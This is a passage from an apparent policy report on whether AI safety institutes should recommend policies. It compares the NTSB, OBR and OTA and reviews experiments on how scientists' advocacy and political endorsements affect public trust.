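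The early release could have moved markets, and was serious enough to explain the resignation even without the letter. But Hughes left three days after his letter embarrassed the Chancellor, and a future chair considering a similar letter will remember that. The Treasury Committee's veto did not protect him because it covers only dismissals.

### The NTSB's duty to recommend

Congress created the NTSB within the new Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully separate in 1974. The department writes many of the rules for transport, so its own decisions may be among the causes of an accident. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents involving railways, roads, ships and pipelines. Its members determine the probable cause and issue recommendations to prevent similar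 accidents.

The law requires the NTSB's reports to Congress and other authorities to "advocate meaningful responses" to the risk of similar accidents and "propose corrective action", according to the text on the legal site CounselStack. The board lists advocacy for its recommendations as part of its mission. In 2025 it testified to state legislative committees or otherwise supported their work 19 times, on subjects including school buses, speeding and motorcycle helmets. It also posted more than 800 messages on X.

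The NTSB can't make anyone adopt a recommendation. It has a few binding powers, such as hearing appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, but the Federal Aviation Administration and other regulators make the safety rules. When the board sends the Transportation Secretary a recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, according to the official text on GovInfo. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and must give reasons for any refusal, which the public can read. Manufacturers and state governments don't have to reply.

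The President nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Three members of one party could still outvote the other two, but anyone who disagreed could publish a dissent, so the public would know the vote had been partisan.

### How the NTSB counts its successes

The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. That is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone, but the figure depends on several choices about how to count.

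- The rate covers only closed recommendations. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open although the board considered the response unacceptable.
- The NTSB decides whether a response is acceptable. It counts a recommendation as a success if the recipient solved the problem in a different way that the board approves of.
- A recommendation to several recipients counts once for each of them when it closes, but in most of the board's tables it counts only once when the board issues it. The number issued therefore can't serve as the denominator.

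For 2025 alone, the annual report gives 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones, a success rate of 90 per cent. The NTSB's web page, *Safety Recommendations*, gives 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88 per cent. The page doesn't explain the difference. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, so most of these were issued before 2025.

The 82 per cent figure is also a poor measure of recent performance. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows rates between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in every year from 1988 to 2008. Such small changes suggest that each figure is a running total. If every recipient in 2025 had refused, the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point, because the total includes 13,000 closed recommendations.

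Results for individual regulators are worse. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had ended in unacceptable action or in a replacement recommendation after another crash. A replacement isn't always a refusal, so the count probably overstates the failures. A high adoption rate wouldn't prove that the board had changed anyone's mind, because some recipients would have fixed the problem anyway.

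### The dispute over military helicopters

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both. In March the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations on separating helicopters from planes there, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once.

Section 373 of the annual defence bill, which the House of Representatives took up in December, restricted military helicopter flights near the airport but let the armed services waive the restriction. AIN's *National Defense Act Undermines DC Airspace Safety* (2025) reports that the section also didn't require helicopters on training flights to use ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position to others nearby. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, thought the section would undo the protections introduced after the crash. She wrote to the leaders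 of the armed services committees and on 10 December held a press conference, which Huber (2025), in *NTSB chair angrily denounces DCA airspace Defense Act provisions*, called highly unusual. KNPR (2025) quotes her as saying "If it sounds like I'm mad, I am mad" and calling the section "a safety whitewash" and "shameful".

Homendy told Congress to change a named section of a bill on the day the House passed it by 312 to 112. The board had not yet finished its investigation, although it had already identified the lack of separation as a danger. The British guidance on giving evidence to committees would discourage a civil servant from saying anything like this about a contested policy.

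She criticised the provision and not a party, so her statement wasn't partisan. Politicians in both parties agreed with her. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Who Thinks It's a Good Idea* that nobody even knew who had inserted the section. Troy Nehls, the Republican chairman of the House aviation subcommittee, said it did "little, if anything" to make the airspace safer, though he had voted for the bill (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls' *House Aviation Chairman Troy E. Nehls Expresses Concerns with Section 373* (2025)).

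Congress passed the bill with the section in it. The Senate then approved a separate bill to tighten the rules. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 with 75 findings and 50 recommendations. Six months later Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, was still complaining about slow progress. Her outburst hadn't won the argument, but it hadn't visibly hurt the board, and she was still its chair in November 2026.

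### The removal of board members

Alvin Brown, a Democrat appointed by President Biden, was one of two less outspoken NTSB members who lost their posts. On 5 May 2025 a short White House email ended his term immediately and gave no reason, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, although the law allows the President to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2026 the Senate confirmed his replacement, John DeLeeuw, by 50 votes to 45 along party lines (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026)).

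On 6 March President Trump also fired Todd Inman, a Republican. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job and harassing staff. Inman denied the reports (Transport Topics, *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*) and called his removal a political hit job. Michael Graham, the vice chairman, then announced his retirement. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that this would leave three members unless the Senate filled a seat by 2 October. The limit of three members from one party doesn't require a president to appoint anyone from the other, so he can also change the balance by leaving seats empty.

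Brown sued and lost. In June 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the President from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission. On 31 October Judge Dabney Friedrich applied the same reasoning to the NTSB, because its members also exercise executive power. *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports that she accepted that Trump had broken the statutory limit on removal but held that the limit couldn't bind him. She listed investigating accidents among the board's executive functions. If the NTSB, which can't regulate airlines, has too much executive power for Congress to protect its members, an American AI institute that investigates companies will probably have the same problem.

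Nobody has shown that either removal was connected to a recommendation, but removals can affect how people interpret the board's later statements. In November 2026 the NTSB publicly criticised a New York Times Magazine article that asked whether flying was becoming less safe and described a system under strain during Trump's administration. *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*, by Daleo, reports that the board said the article "sensationalizes and politicizes tragedies" and distorted its remarks. The board may simply have wanted to be accurate, as its accident figures don't show a clear decline in safety. But a reader who knows about the removals of Brown and Inman may wonder whether it was also protecting itself from the White House.

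### What a rule in advance can do

| | OBR | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Policy advice | May not consider alternatives to government policy | Must propose corrective action and argue for it |
| Official response | The government adopts the forecast or tells Parliament why it disagrees | The Transportation Secretary must reply within 90 days |
| Appointment | By the Chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | By the President, with the Senate's consent and a limit of three members from one party |
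| Removal | By the Chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | By the President; the statute requires a cause, but a court has held that it can't bind him |

The two rules on advice are opposites, but both make it harder to infer a body's politics from whether it gives advice. When the NTSB recommends a new rule for airlines, nobody needs to ask why it spoke up, because Congress requires it to make recommendations. When the OBR declines to discuss a wealth tax, neither supporters nor opponents of the tax can treat its silence as a hint, because it is barred from giving policy advice. AISI has neither rule, so critics can ask why it chose to recommend a particular policy, or whether someone told it to stay silent.

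If an AI institute followed the OBR's rule, it could report that the invented model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and judge how dangerous the model would be under current law and with the developer's current safeguards. It couldn't compare the effects of delaying release and of limiting it to vetted customers. Ministers would have to get that analysis elsewhere, perhaps from people who understand the tests less well. Under the NTSB's rule, the institute would have to say what the developer or the government should change, and then keep asking for those changes.

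The US Office of Technology Assessment tried a middle course. Congress created it in 1972 to advise on science and technology, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Its reports compared possible policies and their likely consequences without recommending one, which made it about as close to Pielke's honest broker as any official body has come. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress cut off its money anyway. Supporters of the cut wanted Congress to set an example by spending less on itself, and argued that the office was slow and other bodies could do its work. Some conservatives also resented its reports from the 1980s that questioned President Reagan's plans for missile defence. It is hard to say how much each reason counted, but avoiding recommendations clearly wasn't enough to save the office. It may even have left the office with fewer allies, because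 no group could point to a policy the office had helped it win.

### Would the NTSB's advantages carry over to AI?

The NTSB issues over a hundred recommendations a year, many of them to companies and agencies whose cooperation it needs, and this seems to have done it little harm. Congress renewed its authority in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. Three features of its work probably help explain this: it usually makes recommendations after an accident, it ties each one to a finding, and nearly everyone shares its goal. AI evaluation has these features only in part.

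An accident shows that a danger is real. In January 2024 a panel came off a Boeing 737 in flight over Oregon. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane, and it issued 19 new recommendations. An AI evaluator usually speaks before any harm has occurred, so a developer can reply, perhaps correctly, that real networks have better defences than the simulated one used in the test, or that criminals won't use the model in this way.

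The Washington collision suggests how much difference this makes. NTSB staff later found evidence in the records of close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in the years before the crash, yet officials left the helicopter route in place until 67 people had died. An AI institute with worrying test results is like someone who noticed those close encounters in 2024. It has good reason to speak, but its audience will find it easier to delay acting than it would after a disaster.

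This difference will shrink as AI causes more harm. If AISI could establish which model, if any, the attackers of Britain's benefits department used and which safeguard failed, it could make recommendations as the NTSB does. Such investigations wouldn't help much with loss of control, the main subject of the directors' letter, because waiting for a serious accident would defeat the purpose of the warning.

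The link between finding and recommendation is easiest to follow in a simple case. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail's control mechanism to unscrew. The NTSB made a recommendation to the manufacturer, which changed its manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism.

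Some AI findings lead to advice almost as directly. CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek, for example, readily support advising companies not to give such an agent their passwords. Test results offer much less direct support for a proposal to license all powerful models, because it depends on predictions about how developers would respond, what licensing would cost and whether officials could run the system well. Evaluators also often know less about causes than accident investigators do. They can show that a safeguard failed without knowing what in the model made it fail, so they may not know how to fix it.

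Even a close link shows only that a measure would have helped, not that it is worth the cost. An older NTSB page, *Status definitions*, states that the board doesn't formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. It can leave this out because the FAA and other regulators must consider costs before they make a rule. Britain and America have no general AI regulator to consider costs in this way. If AISI adopted the NTSB's approach today, it would have to either weigh the costs itself, which would take it further from its testing work, or make demands that no particular official had a duty to answer.

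The shared goal is probably the most important of these advantages. Airlines want to prevent crashes almost as much as their passengers do, since a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and scares off customers. The NTSB does worse when safety competes with something else that people value. In 2013 it recommended that states lower the blood-alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 per cent to 0.05. There was good evidence that this would save lives, but the drinks and restaurant trades objected, and more than a decade later only Utah had made the change. The helicopter dispute was similar, because the armed forces wanted freedom to train near the capital.

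AI policy includes goals of both sorts. Nearly everyone wants to keep criminals out of hospital computers, and developers lose business if their products leak customers' passwords. An institute could probably recommend specific security fixes as safely as the NTSB recommends a new lock ring. But people disagree about whether to slow AI development or restrict who may use the best models. Such a policy could cost a developer a great deal of money, while most of the harm it was meant to prevent would fall on other people. A legal duty to recommend probably wouldn't protect an institute in that kind of dispute, just as it didn't protect Nutt, whose council had one.

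## Whether advocacy and partisan statements reduce trust

Alan Johnson dismissed Nutt and Congress cut the CDC's budget, but neither case shows whether the public believed the experts less afterwards. Researchers have studied this by showing people statements from scientists or journals and asking how far they trust the source. The results are easier to interpret after a simple calculation of how much less persuasive a warning is when its audience distrusts the body that issued it.

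### How suspicion weakens a warning

In an example with invented percentages, a minister thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and an institute is about to call it either "dangerous" or "safe". A neutral institute would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10 per cent of safe ones. But the minister may think this institute favours restrictions on AI and would warn about 99 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 safe.

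| | Neutral institute | Institute thought to favour restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous models | 270 | 297 |
| Warnings about safe models | 70 | 420 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 270 / 340 = 79% | 297 / 717 = 41% |
| Dangerous models called safe | 30 | 3 |
| Safe models called safe | 630 | 280 |
| Chance of danger after a "safe" verdict | 30 / 660 = 5% | 3 / 283 = 1% |

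The neutral institute's warning raises the minister's estimate from 30 to 79 per cent, while the suspected institute's warning raises it only to 41 per cent. A "safe" verdict is more convincing from the suspected institute, because if an institute that warns so readily finds nothing wrong with a model, there is probably nothing wrong with it.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same results in one line:

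odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if safe).

The odds before a warning are 3 to 7. A warning from the neutral institute multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and one from the suspected institute multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.6 = 1.65. This multiplier is a fair measure of how credible a warning is.

Whether the difference matters depends on how the minister weighs a missed danger against a false alarm, as it did for the directors who wrote to Burnham. If he thinks them equally bad, he will act on the neutral institute's warning and ignore the other's. If he thinks a missed danger is 30 times as bad, he will restrict the model unless the chance of danger is below about 3 per cent. In that case, only reassurance from the institute suspected of favouring restrictions could persuade him to leave the model alone. A reputation for favouring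 restrictions therefore weakens the warnings that governments mainly created these institutes to give, though an institute with that reputation can still be useful.

The calculation uses the minister's beliefs about the institute, which may be wrong. If he wrongly suspects a neutral institute of bias, he will give too little weight to its warnings and too much to its reassurance. After a reassurance, he will put the remaining danger at 1 per cent when it is 5 per cent.

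A warning can also create suspicion even when the institute recommends nothing. Suppose people give even odds that the institute is neutral or favours restrictions, and it then warns that an AI model is dangerous. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 30 per cent should now be 68 per cent sure that the institute favours restrictions, because such an institute warns more often. A developer who had put the chance at 5 per cent should be 82 per cent sure, and a campaigner who had put it at 80 per cent should be only 55 per cent sure. The warning therefore makes people disagree about the institute's motives as well as about the AI model. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modelled the news media on this idea in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, people judge a source partly by whether it agrees with what they already think, and they do so more when they can't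 find out later who was right. That is a particular problem for forecasts about losing control of AI, such as the one in the AISI directors' letter.

### Advisers who want something, and advisers afraid of seeming to

The discussion so far has assumed that the institute gives its verdicts at fixed rates. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked what an adviser would choose to say if he wanted a somewhat different decision than his listener did.

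In the best-known version of their model, danger lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and only the adviser knows where. The minister chooses how strict to be, and wants strictness to match the danger. The adviser wants it to be higher by an amount *b*. He can say anything at no cost, and the minister can't check. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them all, so the minister can't believe exact figures. But they can still communicate in broad grades. The greatest possible number of grades, *N*, is the largest whole number for which

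2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* is 0.01, the adviser can credibly use seven grades of danger. When it is 0.1, he can use only two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The minister then sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants strictness of 0.4, which is halfway between those two levels, so either message suits him equally well. He prefers the first message when the danger is below 0.3 and the second when it is above, so he tells the truth. Once *b* reaches 0.25, nothing he says can change the minister's mind.

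The adviser's preference for stricter policy does not make policy stricter on average, because the minister allows for it. It leaves both of them worse off, because the minister now has only a rough idea of the danger.

An institute that campaigns for restrictions may convince its audience that its *b* is large. Some people would answer that campaigning only reveals a preference its staff already had, and that the audience is better off knowing. This is a good argument against staff hiding strong views, and it resembles Pielke's complaint about stealth advocacy. But campaigning can also create a preference, since people who have spent months promoting a bill will want it to pass. The model assumes that nobody can check what the adviser says, so it applies best to risk judgements and hardly at all to a test of an open-weight model that others can repeat.

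Stephen Morris, another economist, showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that fear of seeming biased can do as much damage as bias. In his model, an adviser wants the same thing as the decision-maker, but the decision-maker can't be sure of that. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who concludes that affirmative action is the wrong policy but hesitates to tell a policymaker because he might think she is racist and ignore her later advice.

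The same thing could happen to an honest evaluator at an institute that people suspect of favouring restrictions. In the example above, one warning raised a listener's suspicion from 50 to 68 per cent, which makes the next warning less convincing. If the next model might be much more dangerous than this one, the evaluator has a reason to call this one safe and keep her credibility for later. Her audience may realise this and trust warnings even less, because if honest evaluators hold back, a larger share of the remaining warnings comes from biased ones. Morris proved that if advisers care enough about their reputations, they convey no information at all.

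Scientists may be prone to this mistake because they overestimate how much credibility they would lose by speaking. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, surveyed 128 scientists about expressing political views on social media. Many said they hesitated to do so, and on average they expected a larger loss of credibility than the researchers had found in an experiment. Keeping quiet about one's politics is different from withholding a finding, but an institute director who similarly overestimates the loss of credibility may withhold more than is sensible.

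### Experiments on recommending a policy

The best-known experiment on policy advocacy is by John Kotcher and colleagues, who published it in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* In the summer of 2014 they showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one of six Facebook posts by him. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes the posts, which correspond closely to the kinds of statement an AI institute might make:

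- a recent finding, that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million;
- the finding, with information about the risks and impacts of climate change;
- the pros and cons of two policies;
- a call for action on climate change, without saying what action;
- a recommendation to limit emissions from power plants;
- a recommendation to build more nuclear power plants.

Wilson's credibility fell by a statistically significant amount only when he recommended nuclear power, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that even this drop was slight. Trust in climate scientists generally didn't change much either. The participants can't have been objecting to recommendations as such, since Wilson's credibility didn't measurably fall when he recommended limits on power plants. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and Kotcher's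 team suggested that some readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote them.

The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a small one. If the groups were equal, about 200 people read each post, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary), but not a much smaller one. The posts were also mild. According to a co-author's account, The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, Wilson was promoting an interview that participants never saw, and they rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything. One side may therefore distrust an institute before it recommends anything, and staying quiet wouldn't necessarily win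 that side over.

Most of the same team then tested whether the topic mattered. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 Americans part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the dangers, and in the others he added either an uncontroversial proposal or a controversial one. For flu, the uncontroversial proposal was a law requiring signs about hand-washing, and the controversial one was a law requiring everybody to have a flu shot every year.

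Readers rated Wilson's credibility from 1 to 8. Demanding compulsory flu shots lowered it by 0.38 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations. None of the other seven proposals lowered it significantly, and three raised it by 0.26 to 0.29 points: the two on severe weather and the uncontroversial one on climate change. Readers may have thought that a scientist who describes a danger and offers a remedy cares more about the public than one who only describes it. Beall and colleagues found some support for this, because part of the effect on credibility was explained by readers' belief that Wilson wanted to serve the public.

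In a separate test before the experiment, people rated compulsory flu shots the most controversial of the four controversial proposals, at 4.1 out of 5. But they rated the controversial climate proposal 3.8, and it had no effect on Wilson's credibility. Controversy alone therefore doesn't predict the penalty very well. The researchers also disclosed that the questionnaire mistakenly had eight buttons but labels only from 1 to 7. This probably made the answers less precise, but it affected every group, so it is unlikely to have produced the differences between them.

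*Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the published plan for a large American experiment, cites a less reassuring 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to act differently. Recommending a policy can clearly reduce trust, but in the experiments above it often didn't, and the loss depended on which policy the scientist recommended.

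Whether advocacy reduces trust may also depend on how the scientist presents the policy. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) ran experiments in Germany on disputes over closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves near homes. Participants read a news item in which a scientist recommended one side or the other. In half of the items, the scientist claimed that the research proved the policy right. In the rest, the scientist offered the policy as an option and admitted that the research covered only part of the problem. The second style narrowed the gap in trust between people who agreed with the advice and people who opposed it, mainly by raising trust among the opponents.

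This fits Pielke's recommendation, although Post and Bienzeisler's honest broker put forward only one option, while Pielke's sets out several. Every participant also read some advice, so the experiment shows that modest advice reduces trust less than overconfident advice does, but not how it compares with giving no advice.

### Experiments on taking a side

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of the endorsement affected people's trust. In July and August 2021 he recruited 4,260 Americans online. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, and saw a screenshot of it. The others read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then asked both groups how well informed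 and how unbiased they thought *Nature* and American scientists were.

His analysis covered the 3,885 participants who preferred Biden or Trump. The first two columns of figures below give his estimates, in standard deviations. The last column gives their average, weighted by the number of each candidate's supporters in the sample.

| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters | Weighted average |
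|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 | −0.27 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 | −0.22 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

All four effects on Trump supporters were statistically significant, and *Nature* lost a great deal of their trust. Among Biden supporters, only the first effect was significant, and it was small, so *Nature* gained very little trust from them.

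A poll that reported only average trust in American scientists would have shown almost no change, even though Trump supporters trusted them less. An institute that tracks only its overall approval could also miss a loss of trust within one group. Its findings are most useful when they persuade people who would rather not believe them, and a partisan statement drives those people away.

The endorsement also changed behaviour. Zhang offered all participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news sites about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who hadn't seen the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. This was early in the Delta wave, when American internet searches about variants were at their peak, so some people passed up information that might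 have protected their health. The endorsement had little or no effect on what participants thought of Biden and Trump. The Washington Times (2023) quoted the journal's editors as replying that inaction has downsides too. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence of an endorsement that seems to have persuaded hardly anybody.

One result supports the Bayesian account of trust. Before showing people the messages, Zhang asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that it had. They seem to have learned something about *Nature* and revised their opinion of it, since their expectations shouldn't have mattered if the message had merely put them in a partisan mood. A body known for its neutrality therefore probably has the most trust to lose from its first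 partisan statement.

Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis on Zhang's data, obtained almost identical results and tried other methods. They confirmed the main finding, a large effect on trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that people had lost trust in scientists generally. Because they reused Zhang's data, their work doesn't show whether another sample would react in the same way.

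Zhang measured trust only once, within minutes of showing people the endorsement, so he didn't find out whether the effect lasted. He also made sure they saw the endorsement, which most Trump supporters may never have heard of otherwise. And because the message criticised Trump as well as endorsing Biden, the experiment can't show whether the criticism alone would have reduced trust. That matters especially for an AI institute, because its staff are much more likely to criticise a government's AI policy than to tell people how to vote.

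Alabrese and colleagues looked at milder signs of political loyalty. They showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics, with posts based on real tweets that ranged from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. On average, people found the neutral academics the most credible. They rated moderate Democrats 7 per cent less credible than neutral academics and moderate Republicans 9 per cent less. They rated strong Democrats 11 per cent less credible and strong Republicans 39 per cent less. The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,000 new people and got the same main results, which makes this finding more secure than most in this field.

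These averages also combine very different reactions. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic academics about equally, and trusted Republican ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans. They had less confidence in strong Republicans and reacted even worse to Democrats. So only some participants were rewarding neutrality for its own sake, while others mainly disliked the other side.

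In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues tested the effect of research separately from that of party loyalty, using fictional economists who shared research on a politically charged subject, with or without a sign of their own politics. Republicans found economists less credible when their research conflicted with Republican views, even without any such sign, and less credible still when the economist also seemed to be on the left. Democrats found economists more credible when the research suited Democratic views. An institute can therefore lose some trust just by publishing an unwelcome result, as the Bayesian calculation suggested, and a partisan statement adds to that loss.

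*Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement to preserve their institutions' credibility. The experiments support this advice well for endorsements of politicians but much less well for policy recommendations. However, that contrast comes mostly from comparing separate studies. Kotcher's team tested a climate scientist's Facebook posts in 2014, while Zhang tested a famous journal's endorsement in 2021, during a pandemic and less than a year after a bitter election. The speaker, the subject or the year may explain some of the difference between their results. A better test would randomly assign people to read either a recommendation or an endorsement from the same institute.

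### What people say they want from scientists

Surveys suggest that most people don't object to scientists taking part in policy debates. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21 per cent disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter had no view on such questions. An earlier survey by Cologna and others covered about 900 people in the United States and Germany. A co-author wrote in *Scientific American* that 74 per cent of the Americans and 70 per cent of the Germans wanted climate scientists to advocate specific climate policies. Only 59 per cent of the American researchers surveyed thought that climate scientists should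 do so.

An institute's director could easily read too much into these figures, because people who tell a survey that scientists should advocate policies may be imagining policies they like. The flu experiment shows how people can react to a policy they dislike. Cologna and colleagues also found that people who trusted scientists were much more supportive of their involvement in policy, but this doesn't show that involvement creates trust, since people want advice from those they already trust. Right-leaning and conservative people tended to disapprove of scientists' involvement, so here too the average doesn't show the opposition on one side.

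The survey suggests that American results may not apply everywhere. In the United States, liberals trust scientists more than conservatives do. But in most of the 68 countries, the researchers found no clear link between politics and trust in scientists, and in some countries right-leaning people trusted scientists more. The researchers suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology. If so, a British institute's reputation among Conservative or Labour voters could depend less on its own statements than on whether a party leader attacks it.

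### From journals and scientists to a government institute

*Nature* is a private journal and Dr Wilson was one man. Eos notes that people might have reacted differently to his advocacy if it had come from an institution. A government institute also differs from both because a politician can make partisan statements on its behalf, as Lutnick did when CAISI published its DeepSeek results. The experiments above don't show whether people would blame the institute's testers for what a politician says.

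A Finnish study offers some evidence that most Finns distinguished their government's scientists from its politicians during the pandemic, though many of the government's opponents seem to have distrusted both. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) used five surveys from April 2020 to March 2022, with 5,448 respondents in all. It compared trust in the health ministry with trust in the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, a state research body that helped to manage the pandemic. Early in the pandemic, trust in the ministry fell, while trust in the main scientific institutions stayed high. But supporters of the right-wing Finns Party, then in opposition, were less likely than others to trust either body. These surveys can't show what caused the distrust, and the institute hadn't endorsed anybody.

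Distrust of the CDC, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation had more to do with resentment of scientific "elites" than with ideology, according to research reported in the University of Florida's *Support for scientific funding doesn't have to be partisan* (2026). An AI institute that avoids favouring either party could still face this resentment, especially if it recruits many of its staff from a few wealthy companies. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, found that ideology was more strongly linked to trust in some scientific occupations than in others. Results about climate scientists may therefore be a poor guide to trust in AI evaluators, about whom most people probably don't have a firm opinion yet.

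Most people will hear of an evaluation through the press, so journalists' reactions matter too. Alabrese and colleagues gave their profiles to 135 journalists from several countries. On average, the journalists rated Republican academics 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones, and Democrats 5 per cent less, the latter a difference small enough to be due to chance. Liberal journalists were much harder on Republicans, and conservative ones on Democrats. Since the sample was small and contained many liberals, the averages are weak evidence about journalists in general. But they suggest that a partisan statement could affect whether a journalist reports an institute's findings.

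Developers are a different audience from the people in these experiments. A developer has tested its own model and may know more about it than the institute does, so the institute's findings may not change its beliefs much. Its main decision is whether to give the institute access to its next model. If it expects the institute to use the results to campaign for restrictions, it has a reason to refuse or to offer less access, even if it believes every number the institute publishes is correct.

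Loss of access can do as much harm as loss of trust. Suppose the neutral institute in the first example gets poorer access and now detects only 60 per cent of dangerous models, while still giving false warnings about 10 per cent of safe ones. Its warning still raises the chance of danger from 30 per cent to 72 per cent. But after a "safe" verdict, the chance of danger is now 16 per cent, up from 5 per cent with the better access. Surveys of public trust wouldn't detect this, because people might trust the institute as much as before without knowing how little it had been able to test.

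Foreign governments have expert advisers, and some have institutes that can run their own tests. They are likely to worry less about which party an institute prefers than about whether it favours its own country's companies. They have grounds to worry about the American center, which has instructions to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American products. Suppose a European government puts the chance that an American model is dangerous at 30 per cent, and thinks the center would warn about only 40 per cent of dangerous American models and 1 per cent of safe ones. A "safe" verdict would lower the government's estimate only to 21 per cent, while a warning would raise it to 94 per cent. The same government might suspect the center of being too ready to find fault with Chinese models, and discount its warnings about them.

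The same statement may therefore make some audiences trust an institute more and others trust it less. If AISI publicly supported an international agreement to limit AI, some European governments might trust its warnings more because they would think it less beholden to the industry. An American developer might conclude that AISI favours restrictions, and the White House might conclude that it is working for Burnham. None of the experiments measured how developers or foreign governments react to such statements, and AISI depends on both for access to models.

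## Laws and bills that set what an AI institute may say

No British law entitles AISI to test new American models, and according to press reports it lost access to some of them in September 2026. A statute could give an institute a right to test, and could also set out who may dismiss the director and who decides whether to publish a finding. The EU and South Korea have legislated on some of these points and Congress is considering several bills, but British ministers have so far only talked about a law.

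### The dispute over AISI's access

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a small group of approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. American testers got the model, and Anthropic did not publicly explain the difference. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote in a letter that became public that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model.

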